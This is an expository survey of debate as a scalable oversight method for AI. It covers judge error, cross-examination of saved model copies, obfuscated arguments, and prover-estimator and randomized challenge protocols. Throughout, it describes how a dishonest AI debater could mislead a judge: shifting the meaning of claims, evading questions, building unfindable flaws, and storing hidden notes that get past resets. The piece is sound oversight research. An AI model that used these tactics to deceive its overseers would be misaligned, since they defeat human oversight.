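Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also distinguishes random noise in human answers, which a protocol can overcome by asking often enough, from systematic error, which a protocol also needs to be safe against. Irving notes in a comment that systematic bias could cause failure before the choice of debate protocol matters, even if people checked every branch of an argument. Some protocols may still tolerate certain kinds of bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that biases in human evaluators can lead to systematic errors.

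Judges on a more varied panel might share fewer blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares panels that differ in size, judge diversity and how they combine votes.

The error rate also depends on who may appeal. If the loser may ask for one new verdict that replaces the old one, the loser always will, and the error rate stays at 10%. If only the defender may appeal, and one favourable verdict out of three is enough to win, appeals work like repeated attempts to defend a claim. True claims then almost always win, but false ones win 27% of the time.

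Mistakes also build up when a protocol needs several binding verdicts. With a 10% error rate, the judge gets five in a row right only 59% of the time. Using the majority of three verdicts in place of each one raises this to 87%, but requires 15 verdicts. The 2019 rules avoid the build-up by requiring only one verdict, but a mistake in that verdict then decides the whole debate.

### Choosing the rule in advance

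So far, the judge has backed whichever side seems right at the end. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask whether a judge can do better by announcing beforehand a rule that determines who wins after each pair of arguments. They assume the judge can verify any argument but has time for only a few.

In one example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 known increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one for each side, know all the cases and may submit four each. Since both can find four, the politician learns nothing from checking the cases alone.

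The politician can still find out who had more to choose from. One way is to favour countries with seven letters in their name. This has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify. In a more systematic version, the politician ranks all possible submissions at random, separately for each economist, and announces that the higher-ranked submission wins. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 but only 70 ways to choose four from 8, so the wrong economist has the top-ranked submission with probability

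$$\frac{70}{35{,}960+70}\approx 0.2\%.$$

Under this rule, each economist should submit their highest-ranked set whatever the other does. Being allowed to change it after seeing the other's set would not help them, so a no-return rule does no harm.

If the economists know each other's options, Heckett and Conitzer can reduce the error to below 0.01%. The politician highlights a small random selection of submissions for each economist. A highlighted submission beats an ordinary one, and if both are highlighted, a random choice made in advance decides the winner. The economist with 32 examples has about 160 highlighted submissions on average, while the other usually has none.

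These rules depend on the right side having many more arguments available. Heckett and Conitzer prove that, in general, deciding whether any rule always picks the right winner is NP-complete. In debates with several rounds, a rule that works in theory may also depend on what a debater would have said if the opponent had moved differently. A judge who hears only one path through the debate can't check that.

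### When a reply depends on what it answers

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a smaller problem in which the best rules treat equally informative arguments differently. Each of five facts favours either the defender or the challenger, which gives 32 possible cases, and the judge wants to rule for the side that most of them favour. The debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but the judge has time to hear only two.

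If the defender alone speaks, the best rule gets four cases wrong. If both sides name one fact at the same time, the best rule gets the equivalent of five wrong, counting a coin toss as half a mistake. If the challenger replies after hearing the defender, the best rule gets only three wrong. Here is one such rule:

| Defender names | Replies that win for the challenger | Replies that fail |
|---|---|---|
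| fact 1 | fact 2 | facts 3, 4 and 5 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or fact 5 | facts 1 and 4 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 | facts 1, 2 and 5 |
| fact 4 | fact 2 or fact 5 | facts 1 and 3 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or fact 4 | facts 2 and 3 |

Neither fact 1 nor fact 3 is a good enough reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this, even though the facts are independent and equally important.

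People seem to judge replies in a similar way. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students how best to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok, and half chose evidence that it had improved in Manila rather than in Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. They explain that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the debater had no closer one, which means a debater can concede a point without saying so.

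The judge has to commit to the rule before the debate starts and might be tempted to abandon it afterwards, though not in this example. Suppose the defender names fact 1 and the challenger replies with fact 3. If both played as the rule encourages, fact 2 must favour the defender, because the challenger would otherwise have named it. Facts 4 and 5 could each go either way, so the defender has the majority in three of the four possible cases. The judge's best guess is therefore to rule for the defender, which the table also requires.

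The three mistakes disappear if the defender may claim facts without proving them. The defender lists three facts that it claims are in its favour, and the challenger wins by proving that one of them is not. The judge checks only one fact, much as the judge in the circuit protocol checks only one gate. Letting the defender replace a refuted fact would not change who wins, but the judge might have to check three facts instead of one.

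The mistakes also disappear if the defender may openly concede a fact. The five facts form a circle, so that 1 follows 5. If the defender claims a fact, the challenger must answer with one of the next two. If the defender concedes a fact, the challenger must answer with the one before it or one of the next two. Suppose facts 1, 3 and 5 favour the defender, a case that the rule in the table gets wrong. The defender concedes fact 4. The challenger must then show that fact 3, 5 or 1 is on its side, but all three favour the defender, so the defender wins.

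## When does holding debaters to what they said help the honest side?

Debaters using ordinary language can change what a claim means after the opponent replies, which they can't do when they point to facts with fixed meanings. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2019 debates between people and responded by holding debaters to what a claim meant when they made it.

### The physics debates

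The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could mislead the judge. Both knew much more physics than the judge. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explains that this gap represented the one between a very capable AI system and the person supervising it.

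In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters, with few other rules. The results were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. Barnes and colleagues then set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have an advantage clear enough to see without a large statistical comparison. They give no success rate for their final rules, so there is no evidence that they met the target, and they write that their mechanisms still had "a lot of easy-to-find failures".

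Evasion was an early problem. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for a definition to gain time, and added a question to steer the debate elsewhere. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking the framework seemed to do worse than one who presented their own case.

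The later rules, which narrow the debate each round, made it harder to change the subject, but they didn't prevent shifts of meaning.

### One claim with two meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y and argues as follows:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

X has two readings. The first is true but doesn't imply Y, and the second implies Y but is false. If the challenger disputes step 1, the debater claims to have meant the first reading. If the challenger disputes step 2, the debater claims to have meant the second. Each step has a reading that makes it correct, but no single reading works for both. (Philosophers call a similar tactic "motte and bailey": someone makes a bold claim, then retreats to a modest one when challenged.)

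This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces (pushes aside) more water, so the tub overflows. To use made-up numbers, suppose the ice weighs 90 kg, so it has to displace 90 litres of water to float. The air weighs almost nothing, and water fills the space it leaves.

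| Below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 70 litres | 90 litres |
| Air | 20 litres | none |
| Total | 90 litres | 90 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases from 70 to 90 litres, but the water doesn't rise because the air no longer pushes any water aside. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would raise the water, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used the first meaning when defending the claim about displacement and the second when defending the claim that water spills over.

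The honest debater can try to explain the trick in only 250 characters to a judge who is new to the subject, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge also can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because the honest one will be ambiguous too. Even "the iceberg's weight" could include or exclude the very slight lift from the surrounding air.

The honest debater could also ask which meaning the opponent intends. This works if there are only two meanings. But if the concept is complicated, the judge may run out of time to read clarifications while several meanings are still possible, and the dishonest debater can keep choosing among them.

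### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues therefore added a rule that they call cross-examination. AI systems can follow it exactly, because we can save a model's state and run it again later:

1. When a debater makes a claim, raises an objection or answers a question, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask the saved copy a question of up to 200 characters.
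3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. It knows nothing that happened after the moment of saving, so it can't tell which part of the argument is now in dispute.
4. The opponent can repeat the question, for example ten times, with a fresh copy each time, and choose which answer to show the judge.

The questioning takes place out of the judge's sight, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

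In the iceberg debate, the challenger can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air below the waterline. The best next move depends on the answer:

- If the copy says it means only the ice, the challenger disputes the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
- If it says the air counts too, the challenger disputes the claim that displacement increases.
- If different copies give different answers, the challenger can show the judge the contradiction.
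- If the copy avoids the question, the challenger rephrases it, and can quote the evasive answers if this continues.

A dishonest debater who stays consistent exposes the flaw in its argument, while one who is inconsistent gives the opponent something to quote. This argument is weakest against a debater who evades. Barnes and colleagues reply that a dishonest debater needs specific claims to make a case. A debater who won't say whether it accepts a claim shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. But they admit that some combination of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the rule.

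They write that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they give no figures. Barnes told Filan that saved copies helped make their mechanism look much more promising.

Cross-examination prevents a debater from changing what a claim means. But unless another rule forbids it, the debater can still retract the claim, for example by saying "I was wrong about displacement, and here is another argument".

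Some later work uses the same word differently. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also uses it for questioning independent copies, but in a setting where one debater writes out a computation and the other points to an error.

### Computations too large to describe

Cross-examination also lets debate settle a wider range of questions in theory. The halving method for long computations works only if the judge can read what the defender says is in the machine's memory at the midpoint. If the memory holds $2^{100}$ bits, the defender can give only a short description of it, and many different states may fit that description.

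Suppose the computation starts in state A, and the defender falsely claims that it ends in state C. The defender describes the midpoint as B. The defender can then use the iceberg trick again, taking B to be the state that really follows from A if the challenger disputes the first half, or a state that really leads to C if the challenger disputes the second.

In the first round, the challenger may need only one question. If only one state at the midpoint leads to C, that state must differ in at least one bit from the state that follows from A. The challenger asks for one such bit and disputes whichever half the answer makes false.

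After two rounds, the descriptions of the states at both ends of the disputed stretch may also be so vague that each fits exponentially many states. The challenger can't rule out enough of them with a reasonable number of questions.

### A record that nobody writes down

Now suppose the challenger can question copies of the defender saved at the start of the debate. It can ask any copy for the value of any bit in the memory at any step. Even with $2^{100}$ steps and $2^{100}$ bits of memory, the challenger needs only about 200 bits to specify the step and the memory bit.

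Each fresh copy receives a single question and no information about the later debate. If the copies don't answer at random, each answer depends only on the question, so all the possible answers form one enormous table. In effect, the defender fills in every bit for every step before the debate begins and can't change any entry afterward. Nobody has to write the table down, and the judge needs to see only a few entries.

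If the table starts with the correct state and ends with a false result, at least one step in it must be wrong. A challenger who knows the table can find that step and dispute whichever half contains it in each round, until only that step is left. What happens in one step at one place in the memory depends on only a few bits, so the judge can check it. The defender must now state those bits:

- If they match the table, the judge sees that the step is wrong.
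- If they don't, the challenger asks saved copies for one of the bits that differ and quotes the contradiction.

A dishonest defender could also let its copies answer partly at random. If they give one value for a bit slightly more than half the time, and the defender states the other value in the debate, the probability that ten copies all agree with the defender is less than $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Barnes and colleagues work through only this case, in which the copies favour one value for every bit. If the copies instead give each value half the time, ten of them will contradict one another 99.8% of the time.

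An honest defender has nothing to hide. It works out the true table and answers every question from it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The table can also hold evidence too long for anyone to read in full. NEXP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has evidence, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect it to be larger.

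For example, suppose a short program computes whether any two points in a network of $2^{100}$ points are linked. The problem is to decide whether we can colour each point red, green or blue so that no linked points have the same colour. Every problem in NEXP can be translated into one of this kind. The evidence for a "yes" is a complete colouring, a list of $2^{100}$ colours.

Suppose the defender claims that a valid colouring exists, and the challenger names two linked points. If the defender knows both points before answering, it can always give them different colours, even if no valid colouring exists. Cross-examination prevents this because the challenger asks one saved copy of the defender about the first point and another about the second, and neither copy knows what the other was asked.

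Together, the copies' answers form a complete colouring. If no valid colouring exists, at least one linked pair of points shares a colour, and the challenger chooses that pair. The judge checks that the points are linked and that the two answers match. If a valid colouring does exist, an honest defender answers from it, and the challenger can't find such a pair. So a fast judge can settle the question by checking a single link.

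*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post comparing proposals for supervising AI, accordingly lists ordinary debate under PSPACE and debate with cross-examination under NEXP.

Complexity theorists had already shown that a fast judge can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning two powerful provers, even if both are dishonest, provided they are kept apart so that they can't coordinate their answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result doesn't carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary black box. A person's judgement is such a box, because we can ask for an answer but can't inspect how the person reached it. Debate avoids this problem because the challenger points to the flaw, so the judge only needs to consult the box about that step.

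### Can one debater predict the other?

The challenger has to know the table, which means knowing what the copies would say without asking them. It can't find the flaw just by asking questions, because if only one link in a network of $2^{100}$ points is bad, even a million random questions will almost certainly miss it.

Barnes and colleagues assume that this is possible because the two debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that this doesn't follow, because two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own puzzle and not know what the other had worked out. Another commenter replied that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained parameters, in effect using a single model that speaks for both sides, but wasn't sure anything like this would work.

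If each debater can predict the other, the dishonest one will struggle to make its copies agree with one another without the challenger predicting their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict it and play paper, but if teammates choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues suspect that cross-examination has no stable way to play, which could make training erratic.

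The theoretical result also assumes optimal play and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes similar assumptions for all the proposals it compares, so its results show what a method could achieve with ideal models. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano write that they never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that models could represent problems efficiently enough to handle arguments that are exponentially long when spelled out for people, but they later concluded that this was too optimistic.

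### Checking a model without an honest opponent

Guan and colleagues show that, for some questions, a judge doesn't need a challenger who predicts the answers. Their judge questions a single model, which may be dishonest, and resets it to a saved state before each question. As in cross-examination, each answer can't depend on the other questions, so the answers act as a fixed record.

Without a challenger to point out the flaw, the judge must find errors through random checks. The method therefore applies only to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. A dishonest model can then reach a false result only by misreporting many of these answers, and a few random checks will probably expose it. An error-correcting code lets the judge check the ordinary steps without reading the whole record.

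In one experiment, the black box was an image classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the result was a majority vote over up to 67 million of its predictions. The judge had to query the classifier only about 76 times, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. But robustness is a strict condition. An argument isn't robust if one wrong human judgement would make it fail, and the judge still needs someone to find the error in such arguments.

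Guan and colleagues add that their guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the reset doesn't reach. Cross-examination has the same weakness. If a debater could leave a note for its saved copies about which claim is now in dispute, the copies could adjust their answers to suit.

### Versions for people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes for their human debates. They call one of them "good-faith backtracking":

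1. The challenger asks what an earlier claim meant and gets an answer it didn't expect.
2. The debate goes back to the round in which the claim appeared.
3. The debater who made the claim confirms the answer and is held to it from then on.
4. They replay the debate from that round, and the challenger may make different moves.

Suppose the challenger in the iceberg debate assumes "the iceberg" includes the air, so it disputes the claim that displacement increases. The dishonest debater then says it meant only the ice. The debate goes back with that meaning fixed, and the challenger disputes the claim about spilling water instead.

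This rule lets the challenger go back and choose again what to dispute when the other debater shifts the meaning of a claim. The challenger gets this second choice because the other debater must not reinterpret its claims. With saved copies, the challenger wouldn't need to go back, because it could find out what a claim meant before choosing what to dispute.

If a debate runs to the end without going back, both sides correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, so it is as if they had committed to those answers at the start. But a debater who expects to lose can keep claiming to be surprised, and each claim restarts part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues note that a debate could take exponentially long this way, so the rule depends on good faith. They accept this because the human debates are meant to test rules for AI systems, which wouldn't need the substitute. Barnes and Christiano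 also recommend that human debaters tell each other in advance how they intend to answer.

The other substitute uses teams of two and relies less on good faith. One member of each team debates while their partners wait outside. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If the challenger suspects that an answer has shifted, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate and the notes up to the original claim, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the person who had been outside. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate.

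The idea is that a debater who bends an answer to suit the current dispute will give a noticeably different answer from a partner who doesn't know what the dispute is. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version when they proposed it.

### Honest answers that don't match

Readers quickly found a flaw in the team version. Even if the two answers are identical, a blind guess is right half the time. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of winning the debate can therefore raise its chance to 50% by challenging any answer.

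One reader suggested using only yes-or-no questions, with the challenger winning outright if the two teammates answer differently. This removes the gain from blind guessing, but teammates could agree to always say "yes". To counter that, the challenger could word questions so that "yes" helps its own case, or a rule could reverse the wording at random for one of the teammates. Some shifts of meaning are also hard to catch with yes-or-no questions. In a word-guessing game, for example, a player might have no word in mind and keep changing the possibilities to avoid defeat. Asking both teammates for the word would expose this, but if they are asked only whether there is a word, the partner could follow the notes and say "yes".

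The proposal also puts honest teams at risk. A challenger could ask an obscure, irrelevant question, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two honest teammates could easily disagree and lose under this rule. Open questions pose a related problem. If one teammate says "dog" and the other says "canine", someone has to decide whether the difference matters, which was the purpose of the guess in the original version.

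Guan and colleagues use a similar check when they replace a resettable model with two provers who can't communicate. The judge puts all the questions to the first prover, repeats one at random to the second, and rejects the claim if the answers differ. In their proof, honest provers always agree because they follow the same fixed procedure. This doesn't hold for people or for language models whose output is partly random.

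This matters for saved copies too, because the opponent can ask the same question ten times and show the judge only the worst answer. Suppose each copy of an honest debater has a small chance of giving a stray answer, independently of the others:

| Chance of a stray answer from one copy | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |

A judge who treats any contradiction as proof of dishonesty would often rule against the honest side. Showing the judge all ten answers would help. If nine match what the debater said in the debate, the tenth is probably a slip, but if most contradict it, the debater has probably changed the meaning.

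## Can an honest debater with limited computing power win on a single path through the argument?

Cross-examination catches a debater who changes what a claim meant, but not one who makes clear claims without knowing which of them is false. Barnes pointed out this weakness in 2020, and researchers call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, but neither can find it.

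### A flaw that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number $x$ that is the product of two large secret primes, say 300 digits each. A fast test shows that $x$ isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. The smaller factor would have to lie between 2 and the square root of $x$, so the debater splits this range in two and makes two claims:

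1. $x$ has no factor in the lower half.
2. $x$ has no factor in the upper half.

One of these is false, and the challenger has to choose which to dispute. The debaters then keep halving the disputed range, as in the prime count, until the judge can check what remains with one division. The honest debater could work out which half was wrong in the prime count, but here it has to guess about 1,000 times in a row. A challenger who could reliably pick the false half could also factor $x$.

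The same trick works without factoring. To argue for a false statement F, the defender picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. It then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Otherwise, the first claim is false. The challenger knows that exactly one claim is wrong but can only guess which, and the defender can split whichever claim the challenger picks in a similar way. Barnes's team found that people could build obfuscated arguments for the physics questions they were debating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debate may tend towards such arguments in some settings.

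Suppose an argument splits each claim into three parts, and whenever a claim is false, exactly one of its parts is false. After four levels there are 81 final claims, one of which is false. A challenger who guesses at every level reaches it with probability

$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^4=\tfrac1{81}\approx 1.2\%.$$

Otherwise the debate ends at a true claim and the defender wins.

The judge learns almost nothing from such a win. A sound argument always survives the final check, and the flawed one survives 80 times out of 81. If the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, the win raises that confidence to only 50.3%.

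The honest debater can tell the judge that the argument must have a flaw somewhere, even though it can't find the flaw. But a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge believes challengers who say this, no long argument can win, and if the judge doesn't, long false arguments win.

Letting the challenger go back solves the problem only if the argument is small enough to search. With the 81 claims, a challenger who reached a true final claim could return and try another, and would find the false one after 41 attempts on average. In the factoring argument, the search might take around $10^{300}$ attempts.

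### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by giving up recursion. Much as in the circuit protocol, the defender writes out the whole argument and the judge checks only the step that the challenger disputes, but here each step is one that a person could judge. In the factoring example, the honest debater can follow these rules because the fast test is short, while the dishonest debater can't because its argument has more steps than anyone could write down.

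Suppose the argument is a computation with $T$ steps, some of which require human judgement. The honest side needs time proportional to $T\log T$, which is not much more than it takes to solve the problem. The judge has to ask people a fixed number of questions, however large $T$ is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits both the honest side's computation and the number of human judgements. According to the published version, the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For a model trained to draft contracts, people would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

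A no-return rule costs the honest side nothing here. The challenger can redo every step before it objects, so it needs only one objection.

People don't always agree, so the main theorem treats a human answer as a random draw. It uses the step-by-step format in which the defender estimates the probability that each answer is "yes" and the first objection ends the debate. After each estimate, each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number. The two numbers together determine the answer used in the debate, so neither side can control it alone. If the challenger objects, the judge asks many people the question and rules for the defender if the share who say "yes" is close enough to the stated probability. If the challenger never objects, the answer at the end of the computation decides the debate.

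In the paper's example, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. The defender leaves out one study and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would see such a flaw in it. If the challenger objects and about three quarters of the raters see the flaw, the defender wins.

A dishonest defender could shift each probability by too little for the judge to notice, and over many steps the shifts could add up. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be stable, meaning that there is a number $K$ such that if no human answer changes in probability by more than $\varepsilon$, the final result changes in probability by less than $K\varepsilon$. For example, an argument that needs 100 separate "yes" answers always succeeds if each is certain, but succeeds only 37% of the time if each has an independent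 probability of 99%. Lowering each probability by 0.01 lowers the probability of success by 0.63, so $K$ must be more than 63. An argument that rests on one question, chosen at random from a fixed list, is about as stable as possible, with $K$ close to 1.

The number of human answers grows with $K^2$, and it can be very large even when $K$ is constant. With $K=1$ and the constants in the paper's protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers to check one disputed step. The theorem then guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority result of 101 debates would raise this guarantee to about 98%.

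The more basic limitation is that the defender has to write everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making a programmer document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The defender can easily do this for an argument with 81 final claims, but not for one that splits each claim into three at each of 40 levels, which has more than $10^{19}$ final claims.

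### Doubting an argument without naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings recursion back but no longer asks the challenger to find the flaw. The challenger (the "estimator") only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The defender (the "prover") then tries to show that one of these estimates is wrong:

1. The defender says whether the original claim is true, and the challenger estimates the probability that it is.
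2. The defender says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts whose answers settle it.
3. The challenger gives a probability for every combination of answers to the parts.
4. If these new estimates imply a different probability for the claim than the old one, the challenger has been inconsistent. The defender gains the difference if it named the right direction in step 2, and loses it if it named the wrong one.
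5. The defender picks one of the parts, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with the challenger's estimate for that part.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and the defender gains or loses in the same way.

The defender also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if its answer agrees with the challenger's first estimate. The challenger loses whatever the defender gains.

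Here is how an honest challenger can handle the argument with 81 final claims. It knows that the conclusion is false and that one part in three is to blame, and it spreads its doubt evenly:

| Level | Estimated probability that a given claim is true |
|---|---|
| Original claim | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 8/9 |
| 3 | 26/27 |
| 4 | 80/81 |

These estimates are consistent. At level 1 the challenger says that exactly one of the three parts is false, so the probability that all three are true is 0, which matches its estimate for the original claim. At level 2, the probability that all three are true is 2/3, and so on. (This is why the challenger has to estimate combinations. If it treated the three parts at level 1 as independent, they would all be true with probability 8/27, and it would lose points for inconsistency.)

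Suppose the defender says that the last estimate, 80/81, is too low. It doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the final claim is true 80 times out of 81. The defender gains 1/81 when the claim is true and loses 80/81 when it is false, so its average gain from hiding the flaw is zero, even though the challenger never finds the flaw.

A defender who knew where the flaw was could do better by picking a part it knew to be true. The main theorem limits this advantage by showing that, for any fixed defender, there is a challenger with somewhat more computing power whose estimates the defender can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with uniform estimates, corrects them whenever the defender could exploit an error, and shows that a limited number of corrections is enough.

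Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good challenger exists, but training would still have to find it. The computing power the challenger needs also grows exponentially, by a factor of $2^{3q}$ for a claim split into $q$ parts. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the defender can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

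### Why the argument has to tolerate errors

Letting the challenger spread its doubt across the parts of a claim can hurt an honest defender. Suppose a true claim depends on 99 parts, all of them true. A dishonest challenger says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. If the challenger is right, the claim is certainly false, yet its probability for each part is off by only 1/99, so the defender gains little by disputing any one of them.

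Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest defender to use stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being answered wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. With 99 necessary parts, $\rho$ is 99. If the conclusion instead rests on what a majority of studies found, and two thirds of them support it, $\rho$ is only 4. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition to this one.)

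To see why stability helps, suppose that $\rho$ is 4 and the challenger gives a true claim a probability of 0. To be consistent, its estimate for at least one part must be off by 1/4 or more. The defender picks that part. Some estimate must then be off by at least 1/16 at the next level and at least 1/64 at the one after that, where the judge decides. The rules multiply the stakes by $\rho$ in each round, so an error of 1/64 now carries the same penalty as an error of 1 three rounds earlier. With 99 necessary parts, the error could shrink to less than one in 970,000 over the same three levels, and the penalty would be tiny even with the stakes quadrupling each round.

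The challenger may therefore go back on an earlier estimate, but it incurs a penalty for the difference, and that penalty increases as the debate goes on. This is better targeted than a flat penalty for every reversal, because a challenger whose estimates were reasonable incurs only a small one.

An honest defender who has only unstable arguments can lose, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated arguments and errs on the side of rejecting both. The defender needs only one stable argument, but some true claims may not have one. Mathematical claims are a likely example, since a single wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and debate the rest.

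The defender must also know the correct answer to every part. Irving explains in a comment that without this condition, one could rewrite a problem using polynomials so that there is always plenty of independent evidence for the answer. The argument would then technically be stable, but that wouldn't help a debater who couldn't evaluate the evidence.

If these conditions hold, training should reward correct answers, provided it reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will respond as well as it can. If the defender goes first, the theorem guarantees that the defender answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly. A 95% guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be 1%. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, each of the two conditions, stability and knowing the answers, can then fail on at most about 4 questions in 100,000.

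The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, not for each one. Because the challenger has to adapt to the defender, the paper recommends updating the challenger several times during training for each update to the defender.

### Choosing what to challenge at random

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a protocol in which the challenger doesn't need to find the flaw or estimate anything. In their example, an AI system has done a social science research project and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The debaters agree that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

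Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender says that 66 of them, or two thirds, meet this description. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over one in four, of finding a false claim.

If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and a random pick might find that error only one time in 50. The protocol rules out arguments this fragile.

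To decide which arguments to allow, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Give each part $i$ of the argument a weight $t_i\ge 0$, so that any set $B$ of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such } B.$$

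In the first case, at least 17 of the 66 papers must be in error to overturn the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is the total, 66/17, or about 3.9. (With exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers, it is 4.) In the second case, each of the 50 papers gets a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. A challenger who picks parts in proportion to these weights has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking an error. This measure is equivalent to the stability condition from prover-estimator debate.

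A debate goes as follows:

1. The defender splits the claim into parts and gives an answer for each. If these answers don't support the claim, it loses.
2. The challenger calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, the defender loses.
3. The challenger picks a part at random, using the weights, and they repeat the process with the defender's answer for that part.
4. After $d$ levels, the judge checks the last answer. The defender wins if it is correct.

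An honest defender with a suitable argument always wins, because all its answers are correct. A defender who starts with a false claim has at least a $1/\rho$ chance at each level of having to defend another false answer, so it loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With a limit of $\rho=4$ and $d=3$ levels, that is 1 in $4^3=64$. If each claim has 99 parts, the argument has $99^3=970{,}299$ paths.

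Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other one does. The challenger's random choice works against every dishonest defender, so unlike in prover-estimator debate, training doesn't have to fit it to a particular opponent. The guarantee also holds for each question separately.

### Second attempts for the challenger

A false claim can still win a single debate up to 63 times out of 64, so Li and colleagues run the debate many times. Because an honest defender never loses a run, one loss shows that the claim is false.

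| Runs | Minimum chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 200 | 96% |
| 300 | 99% |

These repeats give the challenger the second attempts that a single path does not allow, even though each run still forbids returns. Within one run, a challenger who picks a true part cannot go back and pick the part next to it, even if that part is false. A new run starts from the original claim, so the challenger can choose again.

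Allowing a defender repeated attempts is dangerous because a false claim needs to survive only once. Allowing a challenger repeated attempts doesn't carry that risk here, because an honest defender gives no false answers for the challenger to find and is as likely to win the 300th run as the first. The defender also doesn't need to use the same argument in every run, since the 1 in 64 chance applies to each run regardless.

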